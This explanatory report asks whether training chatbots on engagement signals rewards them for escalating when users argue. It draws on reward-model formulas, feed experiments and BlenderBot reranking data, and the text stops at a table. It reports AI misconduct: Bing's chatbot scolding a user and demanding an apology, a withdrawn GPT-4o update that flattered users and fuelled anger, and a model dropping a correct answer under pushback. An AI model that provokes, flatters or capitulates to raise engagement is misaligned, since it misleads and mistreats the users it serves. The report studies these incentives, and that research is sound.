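# Does training chatbots on user engagement reward them for escalating when users argue back?

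## What are engagement signals, and how could they reward escalation?

An engagement signal is a record of user behaviour, such as replying, rating or returning, that a developer uses to train or select a model. Chatbot companies already log this behaviour, so using it costs far less than paying annotators to compare responses, and it comes from the people who use the product. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. For example, conversation length may stand in for satisfaction. A proxy that works well on average can still fail in particular circumstances, and it seems likely to fail when a user is arguing with the chatbot.

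### Ways of answering an objection

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) includes an illustrative exchange in which a user asks for the capital of the United Kingdom and the model answers London. The user replies that this is completely false. The model apologises, tells the user they are right, and names Edinburgh.

The user's objection is pushback, meaning a message that disputes, rejects or resists what the assistant said or wants. The model's reply is capitulation, which means dropping a sound position because the user objected. If the model had first answered Edinburgh, the same objection would have been correct, and changing the answer would have been an ordinary correction rather than capitulation.

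The assistant could also have held, which means keeping its position after pushback, calmly and with reasons. In this case it might have explained that Parliament and the government sit in London, and added that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland, in case that was the source of the disagreement. Or the assistant could have escalated, which means answering pushback with hostility, provocation, emotional pressure, or more insistence without new reasons. For example, it might have asked whether the user ever went to school, repeated "London" in capital letters, or told the user how much their distrust hurts.

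A well-known case dates from February 2023, a week after Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, describes a screenshot in which a user asked when a new film was showing. The bot answered that the film was not out yet because the year was 2022. When the user pointed to the calendar on their phone, the bot suggested that the phone was faulty, told the user "You are wasting my time and yours", and demanded an apology. The bot escalated by scolding the user, which it could have done even if it had been right about the year. Pringle's account does not link this behaviour to training on engagement signals. The bot's closing recommendations included ending the conversation, which is hard to reconcile with a reward for keeping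 people talking.

Amplification means siding with the user and intensifying their anger or mistaken belief. It can look like escalation because it also produces heated text. If the user had claimed that mapmakers were hiding the truth about Edinburgh, an amplifying assistant would have agreed and supplied a motive. The anger is then directed at someone outside the conversation, and the user and the assistant have no quarrel. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "fueling anger" among the faults of a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days, and describes the model as aiming to please. An evaluation that only counted angry messages would confuse amplification with escalation, although the two need nearly opposite remedies.

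Holding a position needs to be distinguished carefully from escalation, because the assistant declines to give way in both cases. Alnasser and colleagues code each response to a challenge on four separate layers. The first records whether the model maintains, modifies, abandons or replaces its claim. The others record whose authority the response relies on, its social manner (validating, neutral or resisting), and the support it offers, from bare assertion to a named source. A model that maintains its claim can still vary on the other three layers. For example, it can apologise warmly and keep its original answer. In this scheme, capitulation concerns the claim, while escalation mostly concerns manner and missing support. Even the "resisting" category is broader than escalation, because it would include polite disagreement.

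Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, draw much the same distinction using a poem that a user likes and the model would judge to be bad. The model can say that it understands the appeal but sees important flaws, or it can say that the poem is bad and the user is wrong to like it. Both replies express the same judgment but treat the user differently, and the paper calls the courteous one "receptive independence". Isley and colleagues also tested how much the manner of a reply can change while its position stays the same. They took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, selected cases where the top comment said yes, and had a language model rewrite those comments to engage more with the asker's point of view. The rewrites scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on a measure of receptiveness and kept the same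 verdict in 97.9% of cases. Nobody in this test was arguing back, so it shows only that text can be firm without being hostile, which is what the definition of holding requires.

The case is borderline when a user objects a third time without offering anything new. An assistant that restates its reason with the same force is still holding its position. It escalates if it becomes more forceful without giving better reasons.

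### Signals that developers collect

A continuation signal measures whether, or how much, the user writes after the assistant's message. The simplest version scores the message 1 if the user replied and 0 otherwise. Some variants add a time limit, and others count the words in the user's next message. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta uses a ten-minute limit for its character chatbots. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) uses an adjustable label on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. A response scored 1 only if the user sent at least K more messages, so K = 1 records whether the user replied, and a larger K records whether the user kept writing for longer.

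A return signal measures whether the user comes back on a later day. The industry calls this retention. Irvine and colleagues define day-X retention as the fraction of users who talk to the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. Developers commonly target day-30 retention.

Thumbs feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user gives to a response. Star ratings and emoji reactions are similar and share its main weakness, which is that most people never leave any. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI assistant put a "love" reaction on roughly 0.1% of its messages.

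These signals differ in coverage as well as in meaning. Every assistant message gets a continuation label, because silence counts as a 0, but very few messages get a rating. A return label applies to a person and a day, so it is hard to tell which of the forty messages in the previous day's conversation brought the user back. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much more difficult to model. Continuation signals are presumably appealing partly because they are plentiful, quick to collect, and tied to individual messages.

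### From logged conversations to training pressure

These records change a chatbot only if a developer uses them. Developers usually start by splitting logged conversations so that each assistant message, together with everything before it, becomes one training example. The Chai dataset held 50 million partial conversations of this kind. The developer then labels each message using the log, for instance by whether the user replied, so no one has to read the message or judge its quality.

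The next step is to train a reward model, a model that predicts how good a response is and whose score the developer then uses to train or select responses. With engagement labels, "good" simply means "likely to have the label 1". In the notation of Irvine and colleagues, slightly simplified, the score of a response r is

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, conversation so far),

where y is the label. The user's next message appears nowhere on the right-hand side. During training it determined y, and by the time the reward model scores a fresh response the user has not written anything yet. So the reward model has to find features of the response itself that tended to precede a 1.

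The developer can then use the score for reranking, in which the chatbot generates several candidate responses and sends the one the reward model rates highest. Irvine and colleagues generally used four candidates. Reranking doesn't change the chatbot's parameters, so it can only pick responses the chatbot would sometimes have written anyway, but it can make rare ones more common. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's candidates in some dispute are provocative (an invented figure). At least one candidate would then be provocative about 8% of the time with four candidates, and about 33% of the time with twenty. If the reward model rated provocative responses above the others, the chatbot would send one in all of those cases.

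Reinforcement learning removes even this limit. OpenAI says it gives the model a prompt, rates its responses using several reward signals, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. If the ratings favour provocation, a model that provokes users 2% of the time can come to do so 10% of the time. Developers usually restrain the process by penalising drift from the original model and by mixing in other rewards. Han and colleagues, for example, gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted love reactions. The weights matter a great deal. OpenAI believes that a set of changes in the withdrawn GPT-4o update, including a new thumbs reward, weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

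Engagement signals can also influence a chatbot without a reward model. Before a release, companies run A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare how the groups behave. If a developer keeps whichever version people talk to longest, conversation length has shaped the product even though no training step used it.

### What a reply does and does not record

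The simplest continuation label is 1 whenever the user replies. In the London exchange, the label is 1 if the user answers "thanks, I was thinking of Scotland". It is also 1 if the assistant was insulting and the user answers with a paragraph of abuse. If the developer counts words instead, the abuse probably scores higher than the thanks. If the user is satisfied and closes the window without replying, the label is 0. The worry is that engagement signals could reward escalation, because an angry reply scores the same as a pleased one and both score higher than a satisfied user's silence.

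Developers know about the problem. Pang, Roller and colleagues trained rerankers for Meta's BlenderBot chatbot on labels like these. In their 2023 paper, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, they note that a long human response might be "a tirade against previous bot turns".

The ambiguity seems common in ordinary use. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled the user messages in 109 conversations from two public collections. Later messages often contained negative feedback, and praise was rare. In the collection that better reflects everyday use, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards contained some kind of feedback. The researchers counted even rephrasing a request as negative feedback, and most of these users were trying to get a task done rather than arguing with the model. Still, a developer who treated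 each further message as approval would have misread many of them.

An obvious fix is to count only the replies in which users seem pleased, but how well this works depends on how plainly people express displeasure. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested this on 107 English ChatGPT dialogues in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. The task was to identify the user messages that came straight after those responses. The best classifiers working from the users' messages scored around 33% on a measure where guessing would score 17.8%. One of the dissatisfied messages, from a user who wanted an Instagram profile for a watch shop, just said "SHORTER". Open anger is surely easier to detect, so a filter could remove the worst cases, but it would miss a good deal of irritation that looks like ordinary conversation.

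But an ambiguous label does not by itself reward escalation. Provoking users must also make them more likely to reply, and it is not obvious that it does, since some people who feel insulted answer back and others leave. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' messages to ChatGPT, found that messages expressing frustration, such as "thats still wrong", were among the strongest negative predictors of continued engagement. This is a reason not to assume that annoyed users keep talking. It does not settle what provocation would do, because the students were annoyed by answers they thought were mistaken, not by ChatGPT baiting them.

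### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate what the different signals would reward. They give the chance that a user who has just disputed a correct answer takes each action after each kind of response.

| Response | Replies | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Returns later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitulate | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Hold | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Provoke | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

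The story behind the numbers is that a user who gets their way is pleased and has little left to say, while a user whom the assistant provokes often fires back, dislikes the experience and is less likely to come back. Suppose the developer scores responses with

reward = reply + b × (thumbs up − thumbs down) + v × return,

where b and v are weights that the developer chooses. Putting in the numbers gives

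- capitulate: 0.40 + 0.08b + 0.60v
- hold: 0.50 − 0.01b + 0.58v
- provoke: 0.70 − 0.11b + 0.45v

Start with replies alone, so that b and v are both 0. Provoking wins with 0.70, against 0.50 for holding and 0.40 for capitulating.

If the developer now adds thumbs feedback with weight b but still ignores returns, provoking scores higher than capitulating as long as 0.70 − 0.11b is greater than 0.40 + 0.08b, which means b is below 0.30/0.19, or about 1.58. Above that point, capitulating scores highest. Holding never does, because it beats provoking only when b is above 2 and beats capitulating only when b is below about 1.11. Raising the thumbs weight far enough therefore replaces provocation with capitulation rather than with holding, which the developer would presumably want.

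Counting returns can make holding the highest-scoring response. With b = 0 and v = 2, holding scores 1.66, while capitulating and provoking both score 1.60. With b still at 0, holding scores highest only when v is between about 1.54 and 5. Below that range, provoking scores highest because it draws extra replies, and above it, capitulating does because its return rate is slightly higher. Adding thumbs back in can remove holding's lead. At v = 2, capitulating scores highest when b is above about 0.67.

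The example rests on some strong assumptions. It treats all users and all disputes alike. It assumes that the reward model has estimated each probability correctly, and that the chatbot produces all three kinds of response often enough for training to find them. It leaves out the separate rewards for accuracy, helpfulness and safety that most developers add, any of which could outweigh the differences in the table. If only 45% of provoked users wrote back, holding would score highest on replies alone and the incentive to escalate would disappear. The example also assumes high thumbs rates. If ratings were a hundred times rarer, b would have to reach about 158 before capitulating scored higher than provoking, so adding thumbs feedback at a modest weight may have almost no effect.

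The example is realistic in at least one way, since real engagement signals can diverge. Irvine and colleagues ran a thirty-day test on Chai of reward models with different labels. The one that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%, compared with using no reward model. Another, which predicted whether the user would keep the response instead of requesting a new one, lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. These were entertainment chats, and the test did not separate out users who were arguing.

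A company can in principle measure most of the quantities in the table. Its logs record replies, ratings and returns, and it knows its own b and v, though outsiders usually do not. The logs don't directly show how the assistant's response changed users' behavior. An assistant may provoke mainly users who were already angry, and they might have replied at a high rate whatever it wrote. To isolate the effect of the response, the company would have to randomly assign the kind of response among users who had just objected. Measuring returns also takes time, and the Chai retention tests followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

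Someone also has to sort the responses into capitulating, holding and provoking, which is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. When Alnasser and colleagues had two expert annotators independently judge what happened to a model's claim after a challenge, the annotators agreed on 69% of responses. Much of their disagreement was about how far the model had retreated.

### Rewarding a message and rewarding a conversation

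The formula above scores one message at a time, as does much real training. Nie and colleagues take a fixed portion of a past conversation, have the model write only the next response, and score that. The reward can still depend on a prediction about what the user will do, but the conversation doesn't continue, so the reward can't reflect how the response would actually affect the following ten turns.

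This matters for escalation because a quarrel may be lively at first and then end quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provoked user replies with probability 0.70, and after each message sends another with probability 0.20. The expected number of further messages is 0.70 × 1/(1 − 0.20), or 0.875. Suppose a user who meets a calm defence replies with probability 0.50, and after each message sends another with probability 0.60. The expected number is then 0.50 × 1/(1 − 0.60), or 1.25. Provoking the user therefore earns more than a calm defence if the reward counts only the next reply, but less if it counts the whole conversation. Raising K in the Chai label moves the reward part of the way from counting the next reply to counting the whole conversation.

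Rewarding the whole conversation is not safer in general. If quarrels turn out to be long, adding up the reward for all the replies favors starting one. Earlier messages also get credit for later ones, so an assistant could earn reward for a vague first answer that invites an objection, and then for the argument that follows. This kind of training also needs either live users or a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the user in training or testing, to write the user's side of each practice conversation. A simulated user may not lose its temper or patience at the same point as a person.

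Return signals have the opposite problem, because they describe the whole experience and a developer who wants to train on individual messages has to spread one label over many of them. The crude way is to give every message in a session a 1 if the user came back. A provocation in an otherwise useful session then gets the same credit as the useful messages, even if the user came back in spite of it. With enough data, the reward model could average this out, because provocations would appear more often in sessions that users didn't return from. But any single message is likely to have a small, hard-to-detect effect on whether the user comes back the next day.

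## What did recommender systems show about engagement and wellbeing?

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person. Social media companies were using engagement signals to build theirs well before today's chatbots appeared, and outside researchers have since tested these systems on thousands of users. The results help show how far engagement and wellbeing can diverge, and whether hostility keeps people on a platform. They are only indirect evidence about chatbots, because most of these users were reading other people's arguments rather than arguing themselves.

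### How a feed ranks posts

For each post a user might see, the system predicts how likely the user is to take actions such as liking it or commenting on it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results, and ranks the posts from highest total to lowest. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

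In 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point and a comment 30. Suppose a feed ranks posts by expected points, and a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. The photo scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.50. If the same user has a 2% chance of liking an inflammatory political post and a 4% chance of writing an angry comment under it, that post scores 0.02 × 1 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.22. It ranks above the photo, even though the user is ten times as likely to like the photo.

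A ranking like this assumes that people engage with what they want to see, an assumption economists call revealed preference. One problem is that an angry comment counts as much as a friendly one, as it does in a chatbot's continuation signal. Another is that people often keep going willingly and later wish they had stopped.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it, fairly confident that the guest wanted more.

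Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self, which looks ahead, decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app. In the model, only the considered self's benefit counts as the user's real benefit.

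Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".
- W is what the user could have got from spending the same time elsewhere.

A session then has two phases. During the first, the considered self is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to the user. During the second, the considered self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives

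session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the considered self foresees this and the user stays away, so session length is zero. The table below uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1 throughout.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
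| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A company that looked only at session length would see ten items in both the second row and the last, although the user gains a lot in one case and nothing in the other. If the company kept making its content more moreish, sessions would lengthen steadily and then fall to zero when the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

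Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, since what hooks the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, and q stays at 0.8. The benefit then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 when sessions reach about 6.2 items, and declines after that. Sessions keep growing until they reach about 14.5 items, where the benefit is zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only until sessions reach about 6.2 items.

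In the model, the considered self decides whether to visit, while the impulsive self can prolong the stay. That gives some reason to trust whether users return more than whether they continue. But users visit whenever they expect a benefit above zero, so a return visit looks the same whether the expected benefit is 1 or 10.

The model makes the generous assumption that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them. It also assumes that the company only wants to make users happy, yet the company still harms them because it misreads their behaviour. The model doesn't address hostility. Applying it to quarrels would require showing that hostile content is moreish, meaning that it draws people in without giving them much.

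### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American users, the top ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each participant then rated the tweets collected for them, in shuffled order and without knowing which feed each came from. The ranking used Twitter's mix of engagement signals at the time, and participants read the tweets without replying to them.

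Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24) than those in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt angrier and thought worse of the other side after reading the ranked tweets.

Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the ranked selection to the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they reported feeling a little happier as well as angrier. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations, so engagement and stated preference disagreed. Yet Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform.

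Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger and political hostility than Twitter's ranking, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

The audit has some limits. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them from Twitter's own ranking. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Because Twitter combined ten engagement signals, the audit can't show how much of the extra anger came from predicting replies.

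### What happened when researchers hid hostile posts

An audit can show that a ranking favours hostile posts, but testing whether hostility itself increases use requires changing how much of it people see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random half of the participants for six weeks. Text counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten human raters would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion.

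The extension hid about 7% of what the platforms would have shown. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 6.8%. On Twitter the estimated change in time was too small to distinguish from zero, although people opened the site 1.4 fewer times a day. Hostile posts were apparently bringing some people back, as well as keeping them there. Participants spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites that the extension didn't filter, such as Reddit.

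This result is more surprising because text counted as toxic if raters thought it would drive people away. A second experiment suggests an explanation. In a survey, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed 4,120 people posts and varied how many were toxic. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing. The researchers attributed this to curiosity.

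It is less clear whether people were worse off. They seemed to want more money to read more posts like a hateful one than to read more like a neutral one, but the evidence was only suggestive. Swearing alone didn't change the amount they wanted, and people found a post full of swearing more entertaining than a clean version. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, they dropped the statement about welfare from the abstract but kept the findings on use and curiosity. I would treat the engagement result as fairly solid and the wellbeing result as open.

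In the same experiment, participants whose feeds had the toxic material removed wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. These results are the closest the feed experiments come to studying users in an argument, and they suggest that people write more hostile content when they read more of it.

### Reranking experiments with mixed results

Later experiments moved hostile posts down the feed, or changed the ranking in other ways, and found smaller and less consistent effects on use. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension looked for posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. It moved these posts far down the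 feed for one group and added more of them for another. The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline.

While scrolling, people who saw fewer of these posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. The effect had disappeared by the final survey. In the 2024 version of the paper, neither seeing fewer of the posts nor seeing more had a statistically significant effect on time spent, replies, reposts or likes. Hostile political posts did not attract more engagement than moderate political ones.

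*Science* published Piccardi and colleagues' final version in November 2025, and press accounts describe a small drop in engagement. According to The Decoder, participants with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog reports that they engaged with the posts they did see at a slightly higher rate. So at least some of the drop in likes came from people seeing fewer posts.

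*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this type. It assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to one of five alternative rankings or a control group for six months around the same election. One ranking promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion and demoted insults and outrage. Others added news from reliable sources, or replaced political posts with ones that both parties might like. Averaged over the five rankings, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The ranking that demoted insults appeared to follow the same pattern. At least on X, then, the existing ranking did not maximize active time, and a less hostile feed might not have cost the company anything.

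Users of the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on average, and the researchers found no effect on wellbeing. Most of the decline came from the ranking that added news and from one that showed people posts contradicting political stereotypes. The ranking that demoted insults produced no significant decline.

Turning a ranking off is a blunter test, because it removes everything the ranking does. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with random posts in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, and use of the app fell by 35%. The drop in use doesn't isolate the appeal of toxic posts, because a random feed is also worse at finding other things users like, such as cricket highlights. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026)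 paid X users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. The switch had no significant effect on their wellbeing or on how much they disliked the other party.

There is also some evidence that a less toxic feed can be just as enjoyable. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study on Bluesky, a network similar to X. An engagement-based feed tended to amplify toxic posts. A chronological feed and one designed to show a wider range of views both reduced exposure to them, and people still had a good experience.

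Together, the experiments support the claim that hostile content can increase use, though not on every platform. Where researchers could detect an increase, it was about a minute a day. The experiments give much weaker support to the idea that ranking content by engagement makes people unhappy.

### What Facebook got for rewarding comments

None of these experiments isolates comments, the feed's nearest equivalent to a reply in a chat. Facebook's experience comes closer, although outsiders know about it mostly from leaked documents. In January 2018 the company changed its News Feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the internal point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or message, with multipliers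 that depended on how closely the people were connected.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for wellbeing. Research had suggested that talking to friends was better for people than passively watching videos, and he said he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to the documents, Facebook also made the change because comments and other interactions had been declining and it feared that users would eventually leave. Either way, Facebook was using comments as a proxy for conversations that people valued.

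The change worked by the company's own measures. Time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in surveys that Facebook ran repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. People kept returning to a product they rated lower, which is a reason not to treat return visits as a measure of satisfaction.

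Publishers and political parties adapted to the change as well. The head of BuzzFeed complained that its most successful posts were the divisive ones, citing a post about white people that drew 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

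These accounts come from publishers and politicians who had their own reasons to blame Facebook, and there was no control group. Facebook's tests of a correction are better evidence. The new ranking included a boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Zuckerberg did not want to extend it more widely if that would reduce interactions. In 2021 the company began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

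Facebook's emoji reactions are a particularly clear case because the company knew when a user was angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that an "angry" reaction counted five times as much as a like, the same as "love". According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed that the post had made a stronger impression. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that Facebook's own research found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, staff proposed lowering the emoji weights in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment, then cut them to one and a half likes in 2020. Later it reduced the weight of "angry" to zero and made "love"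 and "sad" worth two likes each. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* attributes the final change to evidence that users disliked seeing angry reactions on their posts.

### What carries over to assistants

The clearest difference is that a feed selects other people's quarrels, which users can watch from a safe distance, while an assistant that escalates writes one side of a quarrel with the user. Curiosity about the comments under a nasty post therefore seems a poor guide to what someone does when a chatbot insults them, since there is no crowd to watch. A person who leaves an unpleasant thread may also move on to other posts, so the platform still counts them as engaged, whereas a person who leaves an unpleasant assistant has usually ended the session.

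The feed results are more relevant to amplification. In Milli and colleagues' audit, the feed built from users' own choices kept the attacks on their opponents. An assistant that agrees with an angry user about an ex-partner or a political party offers similar hostility, so it might get thumbs-up ratings as well as replies.

A chatbot also resembles the political parties more than the feed because it writes its own messages, whereas a feed can promote only what somebody has already posted. The parties noticed what got comments and wrote more of it. Reinforcement learning on engagement trains a chatbot to do much the same, without anyone having to notice what works. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform choosing among millions of posts to a host who can engineer chips to maximise how many the guests eat. The comparison fits a chatbot even better, because it writes each message to order.

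Assistants also get more informative signals than feeds do. A feed gets weak signals on a great many items, such as a pause, a like, or most often nothing, and these rarely show why the user reacted that way. An assistant gets a written reply to each message unless the user stops there, and "that's wrong, stop lecturing me" is far more informative than a two-minute pause. The developer therefore has a better chance of telling anger from interest, at least when users are blunt. Platforms have had to look for that information elsewhere, for example in user surveys. But detecting anger doesn't help if the reward treats anger and interest the same. Facebook had separate "angry" and "love" reactions but counted them equally for years.

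Typing a reply also takes more effort than scrolling, so people might act on their considered preferences more in a chat than in a feed. But people tend to answer insults on impulse.

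## What happens when a chatbot is trained to keep people talking?

The closest thing to a direct test used BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot for casual conversation. Pang and colleagues reranked its responses using engagement signals from logs of its public conversations, then checked how often the chosen responses were controversial or unfriendly. Most of the logs are small talk, and the researchers did not look separately at users who were arguing.

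### Choosing the response most likely to get a reply

The logs ran from August 2022 to January 2023 and held 3.1 million messages from the bot and as many from users. Pang and colleagues gave each bot message six labels. The simplest was 1 if the user replied at all. Another required a reply of at least five words, and a third required at least twenty. The other three required a reply of at least five words that separate software classified as joyful, as positive, or as not negative.

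The researchers trained a classifier for each label and used it to rerank 20 candidate responses from BlenderBot and choose one. As a check on reranking itself, they also tried choosing the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability.

GPT-3.5, a language model, judged the behaviour of 200 responses chosen by each method. Separately, crowdworkers compared the responses with ordinary BlenderBot responses. The last column below gives the percentage of comparisons the new response won minus the percentage it lost.

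| Response chosen for | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| Highest probability | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% | +3.0 |
| Any reply | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 |
| Reply of 5+ words | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% | +5.0 |
| Reply of 20+ words | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12.0 |
| 5+ words, not negative | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% | +8.5 |
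| 5+ words, positive | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% | +6.5 |
| 5+ words, joyful | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 |

When Pang and colleagues selected chatbot responses for getting any reply from the user, the share of controversial responses rose from 17.0% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9.0% to 12.5%. Selecting for joyful replies lowered those shares to 8.5% and 6.0%. A joyful reply still had to be at least five words long, so this method made the chatbot milder while still rewarding it for keeping users talking.

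The crowdworkers did not prefer responses selected for getting any reply at all, but they clearly preferred those selected for getting replies of twenty words or more, even though these were unfriendly just as often. A developer who looked only at overall preference would have counted the twenty-word signal as a success and missed the unfriendliness.

### What the judge counted as unfriendly

The examples that Pang and colleagues gave the judge fit the distinctions in this report fairly well. In one, a user complains that dogs need walking everywhere and the bot objects that a daily walk is healthy. They label this disagreement, not unfriendliness. In another, the bot is furious at people who abandoned doves after a wedding, which isn't unfriendly either because the user is not the target. So the unfriendly column leaves out polite disagreement and most amplification. It includes passive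 aggression, such as "Whatever. keep doing you", telling users that they are being defensive, and flippant nonsense, which is rude but not really escalation.

The controversial column uses a much looser standard. The researchers asked the judge only whether the response contained anything controversial, so a sincere opinion about a political dispute could qualify. They point out that suppressing such responses might prevent a chatbot from sharing a user's indignation about injustice. Unfriendliness is therefore the better measure of escalation, and it rose less than controversy did.

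### How much could be chance

With 200 responses per method, the percentages are quite imprecise. If two methods produce a behaviour at rates p₁ and p₂, and n is the number of responses from each, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For controversial responses, p₁ is 0.245, p₂ is 0.170 and n is 200, which gives a standard error of about 4.0 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error.

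| Comparison | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply, minus ordinary BlenderBot | 7.5 ± 7.9 | 3.5 ± 6.1 |
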